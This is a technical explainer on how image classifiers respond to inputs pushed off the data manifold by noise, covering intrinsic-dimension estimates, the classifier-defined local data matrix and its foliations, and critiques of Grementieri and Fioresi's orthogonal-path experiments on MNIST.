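# How classifiers behave on inputs pushed off the data manifold by noise

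## Data manifolds, classifiers and noise: the background

An image classifier is a program trained to assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. To test one with off-manifold noise, an experimenter adds noise to an ordinary image so that it no longer resembles real data, then records which class the classifier predicts and with what confidence. In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) moved a handwritten digit in small steps, each at right angles to a low-dimensional surface on which they conjecture that real digits lie. The classifier still gave a high probability to the original digit after the image looked like static and no person could read it.

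This could be seen as robustness, since the classifier recovered the right digit from an image that a human reader cannot recognize, or equally as a fault, since it was nearly certain about something that looks like static. How much one can conclude about a classifier's reliability from its confidence and accuracy so far from the data depends partly on how one identifies the data manifold, and partly on what counts as a correct answer for such an image.

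### Input space and the data manifold

MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. This input space contains every possible image of that size, including those that show nothing recognisable. The input space has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 150,528 for ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

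Nearly all points in this space are images that look like static. A person could choose the 784 brightness values at random for a lifetime without producing a legible 7. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. (A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does.) The data manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it.

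The data manifold can be described exactly for some artificial images. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64 images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. The input space has 4,096 dimensions, but four numbers determine each heart image: the heart's size, its orientation and its two position coordinates. The hearts therefore form a four-dimensional surface in the input space, and the squares and ellipses form two more.

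Nobody has such a list of controls for handwriting, let alone for photographs, so the manifold hypothesis remains an empirical conjecture for natural images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call it controversial in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, though their own work supports it. They repeat two observations from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Every natural image has close neighbours that can be reached by slightly changing its contrast or brightness, and random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. Both observations are sound, but they don't determine a dimension or rule out a patchwork of pieces with different dimensions.

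### How many dimensions image data have

Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension from the distances between images. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power k. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. Their estimator, a maximum-likelihood method by Levina and Bickel, infers k from that growth. Let Tⱼ be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let m be the number of neighbours in use. The estimate at that image is the reciprocal of the average of log(Tₘ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, m − 1. In high dimensions the neighbours sit at nearly equal distances, the logarithms shrink and the estimate rises. With between 3 and 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues obtained these values:

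| Dataset | Dimensions of input space (n) | Estimated intrinsic dimension (k) | k as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 0.9–1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 0.4–0.8% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 0.02–0.03% |

Other methods give different estimates. On CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 7, 11 and 96 from three alternative estimators. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 6,742 images of the digit 1; six results fell between 7.9 and 13, and the highest was 84.7. Another approach is to pass the images through a narrow layer of a network and find how narrow the layer can be before the network fails to reconstruct them. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reviews such attempts on MNIST, which gave estimates of 10 or fewer, 9, and 5. Huang, Chen and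 Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimated each class separately, using the angles between neighbours as well as the distances. Their calibrated estimates are about 20 for the digit 3 and 14 to 15 for the digit 7, but 16 to 34 for CIFAR-10 birds and 22 to 59 for ImageNet butterflies, depending on the variant of the method.

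Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, give much larger estimates of the manifold's dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that when the noise is slight, such a model pushes a noisy image in a direction that points back towards the manifold. Together, these directions span the dimensions at right angles to the manifold, and the number of dimensions left over is the manifold's own dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this approach gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) reports an MNIST average near 130, using a faster diffusion-based estimator.

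That is roughly ten times the nearest-neighbour figure, which decent evidence suggests is too low. Some of this evidence comes from Pope and colleagues, who generated 10,000 dog pictures with a network whose input had up to 128 freely varying numbers. Their estimates never rose above 32.3, but 128 is only an upper bound on the true dimension, so this test alone is weak evidence. They also added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10 and got estimates between 136 and 197, which they attributed to a lack of samples. The diffusion-based estimator in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* was more accurate on data of known dimension, with an average error of about 13 on a 900-dimensional set. On real images, though, its estimates can't be checked against a known answer, and its automatic method for choosing the noise level stopped giving sensible values when the researchers switched to a stronger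 network architecture.

The data manifold may have no single right dimension, because the estimate depends on the scale at which one looks. A thin doughnut, for example, is a two-dimensional surface from close up and looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. For MNIST, defensible estimates range from around ten to around 150.

### Tangent and orthogonal directions

A circle of radius 1 in the plane is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional input space. Each point on it has a tangent direction, which runs along the circle, and an orthogonal direction, which points straight out from the centre. A step of length 0.1 in the orthogonal direction ends 0.1 away from the circle, but a tangent step of the same length ends only about 0.005 away, because the gap grows with the square of the tangent step. On a k-dimensional manifold in an n-dimensional space, each point has k independent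 tangent directions and n − k orthogonal ones.

The circle also shows how far a point can be from the manifold before "off the manifold" loses its clear meaning. A point slightly outside or inside the circle has one nearest point on it, but the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The reach of a manifold is the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold; for a circle, it equals the radius. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, rely on the classical result that if one moves orthogonally away from a point on the manifold by less than the reach, that point remains the nearest one on the manifold.

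### Logits, softmax, confidence and calibration

For each input, a classifier with ten classes computes ten raw scores, the logits s₁, …, s₁₀. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀))

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the confidence is 93.6%. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 100 to every logit changes nothing, but doubling every logit widens the gaps and raises the confidence to 99.7%. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, and an ordinary digit classifier has no output for "this is not a digit". It can only come close by spreading its probability evenly over the ten digits, which gives a confidence of 10%.

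Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class matches the label. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Accuracy and calibration both depend on the set of labelled inputs as well as the classifier. A classifier that is well calibrated on clean test digits may not be on noisy ones, and measuring its calibration on noisy digits requires labels for them.

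### The inherited label

Experimenters normally give a noisy image the label of the clean image, so a 7 with added noise is still labeled 7. This is uncontroversial when the noise is light. Once the noise hides the digit, the label records where the image came from, but a person looking at the image would not see a 7.

The choice of labels can reverse the assessment of a classifier. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 digits buried in noise and gives the original class each time, with 99% confidence. Under inherited labels, its accuracy is 100% and it is underconfident by one percentage point. If the correct answer is instead taken to be "no digit", the same outputs have an accuracy of zero, because the classifier has no such output, and its confidence is 99 percentage points too high. Accuracy far from the data therefore depends on the labelling convention as well as the classifier.

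The convention has a geometric justification. As long as the displacement is orthogonal to the manifold and shorter than the reach, the clean 7 remains the closest point on the manifold, so the inherited label is also the label of the nearest realistic image. Beyond that distance, this is no longer guaranteed. Nobody knows the limit for real datasets because, as Koulakis and Seibold point out, one can rarely observe quantities such as reach and curvature in realistic data.

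Human legibility is also an imperfect test of whether noise has destroyed a digit. Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, trained a network to rebuild clean MNIST digits from copies with heavy noise, which had a standard deviation of about 0.71 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They show the network rebuilding test digits that were not in its training data. Apparently, a network can use what remains of a digit even when a person would struggle to read it. A classifier that names such a digit may be using real evidence, which a score based on human legibility would miss.

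### Why random noise is almost wholly orthogonal

Moving an image orthogonally to a manifold sounds like a delicate operation. For a low-dimensional manifold, ordinary random noise very nearly does it unaided.

Let the noise consist of n independent Gaussian values, one per pixel value, each with mean zero and variance σ². Its expected squared length is nσ². Noise of this kind favours no direction, so one may rotate the axes until the first k of them lie along the tangent directions at the clean image. All n axes carry the same expected share of the squared length, and the shares add up to one. Each axis therefore carries 1/n on average, and the k tangent directions together carry

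expected tangential share = k/n.

With ten classes, Grementieri and Fioresi's surface has at most k = 9 dimensions. At k = 9, the tangential part of the noise accounts on average for 9/784 of its squared length on MNIST, about 1.1%, and 9/3,072 on CIFAR-10, about 0.3%. The standard deviation of the MNIST share is about half a percentage point. The tangential part is a larger fraction of the noise when measured by length. For typical noise on an MNIST digit, it is about 11% as long as the whole noise vector, which tilts the noise about six degrees away from orthogonal.

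The accuracy of the approximation depends on k, so the disagreement over intrinsic dimension matters here. If the MNIST manifold has 130 dimensions, the tangential share is 130/784, or 16.6%, and the tangential part is about 41% as long as the noise, so "almost wholly orthogonal" would be an overstatement. For ImageNet, by the estimates of Pope and colleagues, the share is a few hundredths of one per cent.

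The calculation treats the manifold as flat, but real ones are presumably curved. Permenter and Yuan give a version for curved manifolds. If n is much larger than k and the noise is short compared with the reach, then with high probability the distance from the clean image to the manifold point nearest the noisy image is at most about √(k/n) times the noisy image's distance from the manifold. In Yan and colleagues' error bound for denoising, noise along the manifold likewise contributes a term proportional to k/n times the total squared noise. Neither result covers noise much longer than the reach, which may well be the regime in which a digit becomes unreadable.

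Within those limits, adding plain Gaussian noise produces nearly the same image as adding noise with its tangential part removed. The classifier may still respond differently to the two, since its output may be sensitive to the small part that the projection removes. The argument also requires noise drawn independently of the classifier. An adversarial perturbation doesn't meet this requirement, because it is a small change chosen by optimisation to alter the prediction, so its direction depends on the classifier.

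The ratio k/n also does not identify the tangent directions, which are needed to take a step exactly orthogonal to the manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues, for example, estimate these directions from data with a diffusion model. Grementieri and Fioresi took them from the derivatives of the classifier under test, so the classifier determines which directions count as noise.

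## The manifold as the classifier itself defines it

A trained classifier with fixed weights w maps each input x to class probabilities p₁, …, p_C, where C is the number of classes. Each probability has a gradient ∇pᵢ, which lists how fast pᵢ changes with each of the n pixel values. The gradient of log pᵢ is ∇pᵢ divided by pᵢ, so it gives relative changes. Grementieri and Fioresi define their manifold using only these C gradients, so the training images affect it only through the weights.

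### The local data matrix

At each input, Grementieri and Fioresi combine the gradients into an n × n matrix, the local data matrix:

G(x, w) = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ

Each term contains an outer product, a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in the gradient times the b-th. The average weights each class by the probability the classifier gives it at x, so G is the expected outer product for a class drawn from those probabilities. The image's true label is not used. The Fisher information matrix from statistics has the same form, but with derivatives taken with respect to the classifier's weights instead of the input. Later papers, starting with *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024), call G the data information matrix.

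The matrix is easiest to understand along one direction at a time. For a direction u,

uᵀGu = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ · u)²

This is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the input moves along u. It is never negative, and since softmax gives every class a positive probability, it is zero only if u is perpendicular to all C gradients. Such directions form the kernel of G, and along them no class probability changes to first order.

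Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* that G is the pullback of the Fisher metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. G measures a step in input space by its effect on the output probabilities, so a step that changes hundreds of pixels has length zero if the probabilities stay the same.

### Why the rank is below the number of classes

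The rank of G is the number of independent directions outside its kernel. There are C gradients, but they are not independent, because the probabilities always sum to one:

p₁∇log p₁ + … + p_C∇log p_C = ∇p₁ + … + ∇p_C = ∇(1) = 0

Any one of the gradients therefore follows from the others, so the rank is at most C − 1. The remaining dimensions make up the kernel.

| Dataset | Dimensions of input space (n) | Classes (C) | Largest possible rank (C − 1) | Smallest possible kernel dimension |
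|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 99 | 2,973 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |

Grementieri and Fioresi's table gives the bounds as 10, 10, 100 and 1,000, although they prove that the rank is strictly smaller than the number of classes. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) gives C − 1 as the exact rank, which is correct if the gradients have no further dependence.

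The bound depends on the labels, not the images. If a two-class network were trained to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, its manifold would have at most one dimension, even though the images would be the same. Grementieri and Fioresi accept that their dimension depends on the classification task and is not directly comparable with estimates of intrinsic dimension.

The kernel contains some ordinary variation in handwriting as well as static, so not every direction in it should be called noise. Suppose that digits near some image vary in k independent ways. Only nine directions lie outside the kernel, so if k is greater than nine, at least k − 9 independent combinations of these variations lie inside it. This gives at least four combinations if k is 13, the top of the nearest-neighbour range for MNIST, and at least about 121 if k is about 130, the diffusion-based average. A slight change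 of slant, which a good digit classifier should ignore, could well be among them. Still, a direction drawn at random from the kernel's 775 dimensions will consist mostly of static.

### How much the output changes

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. For a short step δ in input space, the divergence between the new output and the old one is

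KL(p(x + δ)‖p(x)) = ½ δᵀGδ + terms of third and higher order

Grementieri and Fioresi omit the factor ½ from this expansion. This error doubles the predicted change in the output but doesn't affect the kernel, so the geometry is unchanged. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) includes the factor and builds an adversarial attack from the direction in which δᵀGδ is largest.

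If δ lies in the kernel, the leading term vanishes, which is why Grementieri and Fioresi call the kernel directions the noise directions. However, the expansion is accurate only for short steps. For a general classifier, a long straight line that starts in the kernel may soon leave it, because the gradients change along the way. An orthogonal path accounts for this by recomputing the kernel after every small step.

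### An example with two inputs

A classifier with two inputs, two classes and one linear layer is small enough to work out by hand. Let its logits be

s₁ = 4x₁ + 5x₂ and s₂ = x₁ + x₂

The probabilities depend only on the gap s₁ − s₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose gradient is d = (3, 4). Softmax gives p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−3x₁ − 4x₂)), and differentiating the logarithms gives ∇log p₁ = p₂d and ∇log p₂ = −p₁d. The two gradients point in opposite directions along the same line. Since p₁ + p₂ = 1,

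G = p₁p₂² ddᵀ + p₂p₁² ddᵀ = p₁p₂ ddᵀ

The matrix ddᵀ has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its rank is one, which equals C − 1, and its kernel consists of the multiples of (4, −3), which is perpendicular to d.

At the input (1, 0), the gap is 3, so the classifier chooses class 1 with 95.3% confidence. Moving 100 units along the kernel leads to (81, −60), where the gap is 243 − 240 = 3 and the confidence is still 95.3%. Moving one unit from (1, 0) against d leads to (0.4, −0.8), where the gap is −2 and the probability of class 1 drops to 11.9%. If all the training data had coordinates between 0 and 1, (81, −60) would be very far from all of it, but the classifier would be as confident there as at (1, 0).

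In the example, both probabilities are 50% at the origin, and a step of length 0.1 along d raises p₁ to 62.2%. The exact divergence is 0.0303, while the expansion gives 0.0313 with the factor ½ and 0.0625 without it.

### Logit gradients and flat leaves

The role of d in the example carries over to any number of classes. Since log pᵢ equals sᵢ minus a term shared by all classes, its gradient is

∇log pᵢ = ∇sᵢ − Σₖ pₖ∇sₖ = Σₖ pₖ(∇sᵢ − ∇sₖ)

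Every gradient of a log-probability is therefore a combination of differences between logit gradients. Each of those differences is also a difference between log-probability gradients, because subtracting two of these equations gives ∇log pᵢ − ∇log pⱼ = ∇sᵢ − ∇sⱼ. The differences between logit gradients therefore span the kernel's orthogonal complement, which contains all the directions at right angles to the kernel. In *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) span the same space by subtracting the average of the C logit gradients from each one.

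In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. All inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a linear region, a flat-sided block of input space on which every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The logit gradients and their differences are therefore constant within each region. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) describes a pullback metric for ReLU layers that is likewise constant within each region and jumps at the borders. With softmax, G varies within a region because it contains the probabilities, but its kernel stays the same.

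A step along the kernel therefore leaves the probabilities exactly unchanged until the input reaches the border of its region. The complement also has the same orientation at every point of the region, so flat sheets parallel to it fill the region without overlapping. Grementieri and Fioresi call such a division of space into surfaces a foliation, and each surface a leaf. In the two-input example, the whole plane is one linear region, and the leaves are the straight lines parallel to (3, 4).

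Grementieri and Fioresi need the rank of G to be constant, but rank is hard to measure on a computer because tiny rounding errors can change it. They tracked the trace of G instead, which equals the expected squared length of ∇log p. The trace fell towards the end of training on MNIST, so they ran their experiments on a partly trained network saved after ten epochs, when the trace was still close to its starting value. This is weak evidence of constant rank, because one large eigenvalue and eight zeros can produce the same trace as nine moderate eigenvalues. The later fall is also weak evidence that rank was lost, since a very confident prediction makes the entries of G small without lowering its exact rank. Tron and Fioresi proved that the softmax step removes only one dimension, the one that corresponds to adding the same amount to every logit, provided no probability is exactly zero. Any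 further loss of rank has to come from the logit gradients.

### Frobenius's theorem

For a general classifier, the complement of the kernel changes orientation as the input moves, so leaves may not exist. Each point of input space has a plane of up to C − 1 dimensions attached to it, and leaves exist only if these planes fit together as the tangent planes of surfaces.

Sometimes the planes fit together into surfaces. Grementieri and Fioresi give the example of three-dimensional space without its origin, with a plane at each point perpendicular to the line from the origin. These planes are tangent to spheres centered at the origin, which fill the space like the layers of an onion.

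A car's possible directions of motion are not tangent to any family of surfaces. Three numbers describe the car's state, two for position and one for heading. At any moment a driver can roll the car along its heading or change the heading, but can't slide it sideways, so only two directions of motion are available. If these two directions were tangent to a family of surfaces, the car could never leave the surface on which it started, and some parking spaces would be out of reach. But a driver can park in a space directly to the side by combining the two motions.

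The Lie bracket of two directions of motion, X and Y, detects this. Moving briefly along X, then Y, then back along X and back along Y usually doesn't return to the starting point, and the bracket [X, Y] gives the direction of the gap. By Frobenius's theorem, a smoothly varying field of planes of constant dimension has surfaces tangent to it if and only if the bracket of any two motions within the planes also stays within them. On the spheres, the bracket of rotations about two axes is a rotation about the third, which also stays on the sphere. For the car, the bracket of rolling and turning is a sideways slide, which lies outside the plane of those two motions.

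Grementieri and Fioresi's Theorem 3.1 applies this to a ReLU network with a softmax output. If G has constant rank around an input x, then a surface passes through x whose tangent plane at each of its points is the complement of the kernel there. The proof computes the bracket of two gradients, which involves second derivatives:

[∇log pᵢ, ∇log pⱼ] = H(log pᵢ)∇log pⱼ − H(log pⱼ)∇log pᵢ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. The logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives inside a linear region, so H(log pᵢ) reduces to −Σₖ ∇pₖ(∇sₖ)ᵀ. This matrix maps any vector to a combination of the gradients ∇pₖ, which all lie in the complement. The bracket therefore lies there too, so the surface exists by Frobenius's theorem.

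Inside a single linear region, the argument from logit gradients proves the same conclusion without Frobenius's theorem and also shows that the surfaces are flat. The theorem is useful mainly as a general setting for studying what happens with other activation functions. It is a local result and doesn't connect the leaves to the data. Grementieri and Fioresi state that it can't identify the meaningful leaves, and they use paths between MNIST images as evidence that real digits share one leaf.

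### Level sets exist for smooth classifiers, but leaves may not

The kernel directions are tangent to the level sets of the output, which are the sets of inputs that receive identical probabilities. By the constant rank theorem, this holds for any smooth classifier wherever the rank is locally constant, and it does not depend on ReLU. The leaves, as Grementieri and Fioresi define them, run at right angles to the level sets, and their existence requires the logits to be piecewise linear.

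Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, developed the theory of the level sets for networks with smooth activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. They excluded ReLU because it is not differentiable at zero. They showed that the kernel directions always fit together into surfaces, each of which is one connected piece of a level set. They call these surfaces leaves too, so which family the word refers to depends on the paper.

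One of the paper's examples is a network with two inputs that computes ln(1 + (1 + e^(2x₀+x₁))⁴). The output depends only on 2x₀ + x₁, so the level sets are the straight lines on which this sum is constant. The computed kernel has the direction (1, −2), which runs along those lines. Another example is a function with many local minima, where four separate closed curves belong to the same level set. Inputs on two different curves have identical outputs, but no path through the kernel connects them, because any path between them crosses points with other outputs.

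Tron and Fioresi tested numerically whether leaves exist. They trained networks with three activation functions on MNIST and drew 100 random points from the cube of possible images. At each point they computed the dimension of the complement, then recomputed it after adding all brackets of the gradients that span the complement. If leaves exist, adding the brackets doesn't change the dimension.

| Activation function | Average dimension of the complement | Average dimension with brackets added |
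|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GeLU | 9 | 44.84 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Nine directions form 36 pairs, so the brackets can add at most 36 dimensions, for a total of 45. The sigmoid network averaged 45, so it reached the maximum at every point, and the GeLU network's average was very close to 45. Both networks therefore fail the test about as completely as possible. Their logits are curved, and the second derivatives of the logits add terms to the bracket that generally point out of the complement.

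A path through the kernel is still well defined for a GeLU or sigmoid network because it depends only on the gradients at each step, and the level-set argument still explains why the output hardly changes along it. But one can't describe the path as moving across leaves, or measure an image's noise by its distance from a data leaf, because these networks have no leaves of that kind. Results about the shape of the data leaf in ReLU networks therefore don't apply to them.

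### Singular points and the borders between regions

Even in a ReLU network, the rank of G can differ from place to place. If only one unit in the last hidden layer is active throughout a region, all the logit gradients there are multiples of a single vector, so the rank is at most one. Tron and Fioresi interpret the dimension of a leaf as the number of independent ways a small change to the input can alter the prediction. They call a point singular if the dimension changes in every neighbourhood of it, and a foliation singular if its leaves differ in dimension.

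Smooth networks have singular points too. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* describes a network with two inputs, trained to compute the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The gradient of its output vanishes at a point near the middle of the unit square, so the kernel is two-dimensional there and one-dimensional elsewhere.

Tron and Fioresi proved that the singular points of a ReLU network have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in input space. Softmax never changes the rank, so any change in rank must come from the logit gradients, which change only where the input to some hidden unit passes through zero. Within any region where that input is a linear function, its zeros form a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the space, and a finite number of such sheets has no volume. The argument fails if a unit's input is zero throughout a region, but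 this requires one exact value of the unit's bias, which Tron and Fioresi argue training would produce with probability zero.

An image drawn at random will therefore almost never be singular, but any path from one linear region to another must cross a border. Novelli and colleagues proved that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, the field of planes jumps at the borders in a way that no smoothly varying directions can reproduce. Frobenius's theorem then does not apply to the space as a whole, so they set the field to zero on the borders and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Stefan and Sussmann's generalisation of the theorem, which allows the dimension to vary, then guarantees leaves everywhere.

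This remedy confines each leaf to a single linear region. With the field set to zero at the borders, a motion along a leaf slows down as it approaches a border and never reaches it, and each border point is a leaf by itself. Two digits in different regions therefore can't share a leaf under this definition, which is hard to reconcile with a single data leaf that contains the whole dataset.

One might prefer to leave the field as it is and let the leaves continue across the borders. With two classes this usually works, because the leaves are lines and a line can bend at a border and carry on. With three or more classes it can fail, as a small example shows. Take three inputs and three classes, with logits

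s₁ = x₁ + x₃, s₂ = x₂ + max(0, x₃), s₃ = 0

The border is the plane x₃ = 0. Below it, the differences between logit gradients span the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the leaves are the planes on which x₁ − x₃ is constant. Above it, they span (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the leaves are the planes on which x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is constant. The lower leaf x₁ − x₃ = 0 meets the border along the line where x₁ = 0 and x₂ varies. On that line x₁ + x₂ − x₃ equals x₂, so each point touches a different upper leaf, and this one lower leaf touches every upper leaf.

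A path that stays tangent to the leaves can therefore start on one upper leaf, cross the border, follow a lower leaf and return to a different upper leaf. In this example, such paths connect any two points of the three-dimensional space, although every leaf is two-dimensional. Grementieri and Fioresi's evidence for a single data leaf consists of tangent paths between pairs of digits. If those paths cross borders between linear regions, they do not show that the digits lie on one nine-dimensional surface.

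## Moving an image orthogonally to the classifier's manifold

Grementieri and Fioresi built orthogonal paths for MNIST digits, recomputing the kernel after every step. They also built paths along the leaves from one digit to another, and tried to get from a noisy image back to a clean one. The attempt to return to a clean image is the most informative of these experiments, because the procedure almost guarantees the outcome of the orthogonal path.

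### The network and the procedure

The classifier was a small convolutional network similar to LeNet, an early network for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 channels, a layer of 128 hidden units, and ReLU activations. Grementieri and Fioresi trained it by stochastic gradient descent with batches of 60 images and a learning rate of 0.01. They used the weights saved at step 10,000, the end of the tenth epoch.

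An orthogonal path starts from a test digit x₀ and a direction v, drawn at random once and then kept. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the ten log-probabilities at the current image xₜ.
2. Remove from v its component in the span of those gradients, which has at most nine dimensions. The remainder, Pₜv, lies in the kernel at xₜ.
3. Move a short way along the remainder: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αPₜv, where α is a small number.
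4. Repeat from the new image with the same v.

Picking a new random direction from the 775 available dimensions at each step would make the path wander. Keeping v fixed moves the image steadily away from the digit, because v · Pₜv equals ‖Pₜv‖², which is never negative.

Grementieri and Fioresi present the results as strips of images. The noise increases steadily along each strip until a person can't make out the digit, but the classifier still gives the original class a high probability. They don't report the step size or the number of steps for these paths.

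### Why they used a partly trained network

Grementieri and Fioresi stopped at step 10,000 because the trace of the local data matrix G, which they use as a proxy for its rank, collapses later in training. Growing confidence alone can cause such a collapse. In the earlier example with two inputs, the trace is 25p₁p₂, which is 6.25 where the two classes are equally likely and 0.0025 where the confidence is 99.99%, although the kernel is the same line in both places.

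A small trace makes the kernel harder to compute. Tron and Fioresi measured the eigenvalues of G for a similar network trained to 98% accuracy on MNIST. At MNIST images, the median of the largest eigenvalue was about 10⁻³, and the median of the ninth was about 10⁻¹³ (reading their logarithms as base ten). These medians differ by ten orders of magnitude, but most networks run in seven-digit arithmetic, so rounding errors in G can exceed the smaller eigenvalues.

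In the 2022 journal version, Grementieri and Fioresi report that the rank they computed numerically was always higher than C − 1. Their proof rules this out, so the excess must be rounding error. They also averaged the trace over 1,000 fixed images rather than a batch, as in the preprint, and dropped the preprint's statement that the rank should be C − 1 at almost every point at step 10,000. The constant-rank assumption therefore has no direct numerical support in either version. This lack of support matters for the claims about leaves, but much less for the orthogonal path, which requires only the gradients at each step.

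### How much follows from the construction

Because the output is constant along the kernel within each linear region, infinitely short steps would preserve the confidence indefinitely, as long as the path crossed the borders between regions and didn't slide along one. Real steps introduce small errors because, after a step crosses a border, its direction may not be in the new region's kernel. The confidence in the strips stayed steady, so these errors must have stayed small. In their introduction, Grementieri and Fioresi also attribute the high confidence to the expansion of the divergence in terms of G.

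An untrained network would pass the same test, because it would assign the static the same probabilities as the digit, however meaningless. High confidence at the end of an orthogonal path is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned to recognize digits despite noise.

The noise in the image also comes from the construction. Removing nine of 784 dimensions tilts a random direction by only about six degrees, so the whole path stays in a narrow cone around v. After T steps, the image is roughly the original digit plus αT times v, which is random noise. The six-degree estimate applies to the first step and is less certain for later ones, because the gradients then depend on where the earlier steps have moved the image. But the result would still be mostly noise unless the projection removed far more of v than removing nine random dimensions would.

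The obvious control would be to add v itself, without the projection, which restores the small component to which the classifier may be sensitive. Within one linear region, independent noise with standard deviation σ per pixel shifts the gap between two logits by a random amount whose standard deviation is σ times the length of the gap's gradient. If that length were 2 and σ were 0.5, the typical shift would be 1, which would hardly matter to a gap of 10 but could easily reverse a gap of 0.5. If confidence collapsed under unprojected noise, the confidence in the strips would be due to the projection; otherwise it would be a property of the classifier. Grementieri and Fioresi report no such comparison.

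Tron and Fioresi's eigenvalues suggest that the choice of noise matters. When they fed their MNIST network images with every pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the median of the largest eigenvalue of G was nearly 20,000 times its value at MNIST digits. They attribute this to G shrinking where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they are at digits. Steeper logits could also produce the larger values at random images, so the eigenvalues don't prove that the network's predictions were less confident there, but they give reason to doubt that its output is as stable on all static as it is on the static along an orthogonal path.

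### Aiming the path at another image

The kernel contains many directions besides noise. Replacing the random v with the difference between the current image and a chosen target would move the image towards a recognisable picture. The path would stay orthogonal to the leaves, and the classifier's output would still hardly change.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) ran a control much like this one on ImageNet photographs in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. Their algorithm starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it takes the difference between the target and the current image, removes the component along the gradient of the classifier's loss for the source class, and moves part of the way along the remainder. It then adds a small correction that raises the confidence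 in the source class. It stops if that confidence falls too far below its starting value.

They took about 1,000 source images and five targets for each, and tested two architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S. They tested each in an ordinary version and in an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images altered to fool it. The final images were close to the targets, yet the networks still assigned them to the source class. The straight line from the source to the final image also kept a high confidence on average:

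| Network | Confidence on the source image | Average confidence along the straight line | Root-mean-square difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 |

A difference of 0.008 is less than 1% of the brightness range, so the image that the ordinary ResNet-50 labels "goose" looks like a dog to a person. The correction step also helps explain why the average confidence sometimes exceeds the source's.

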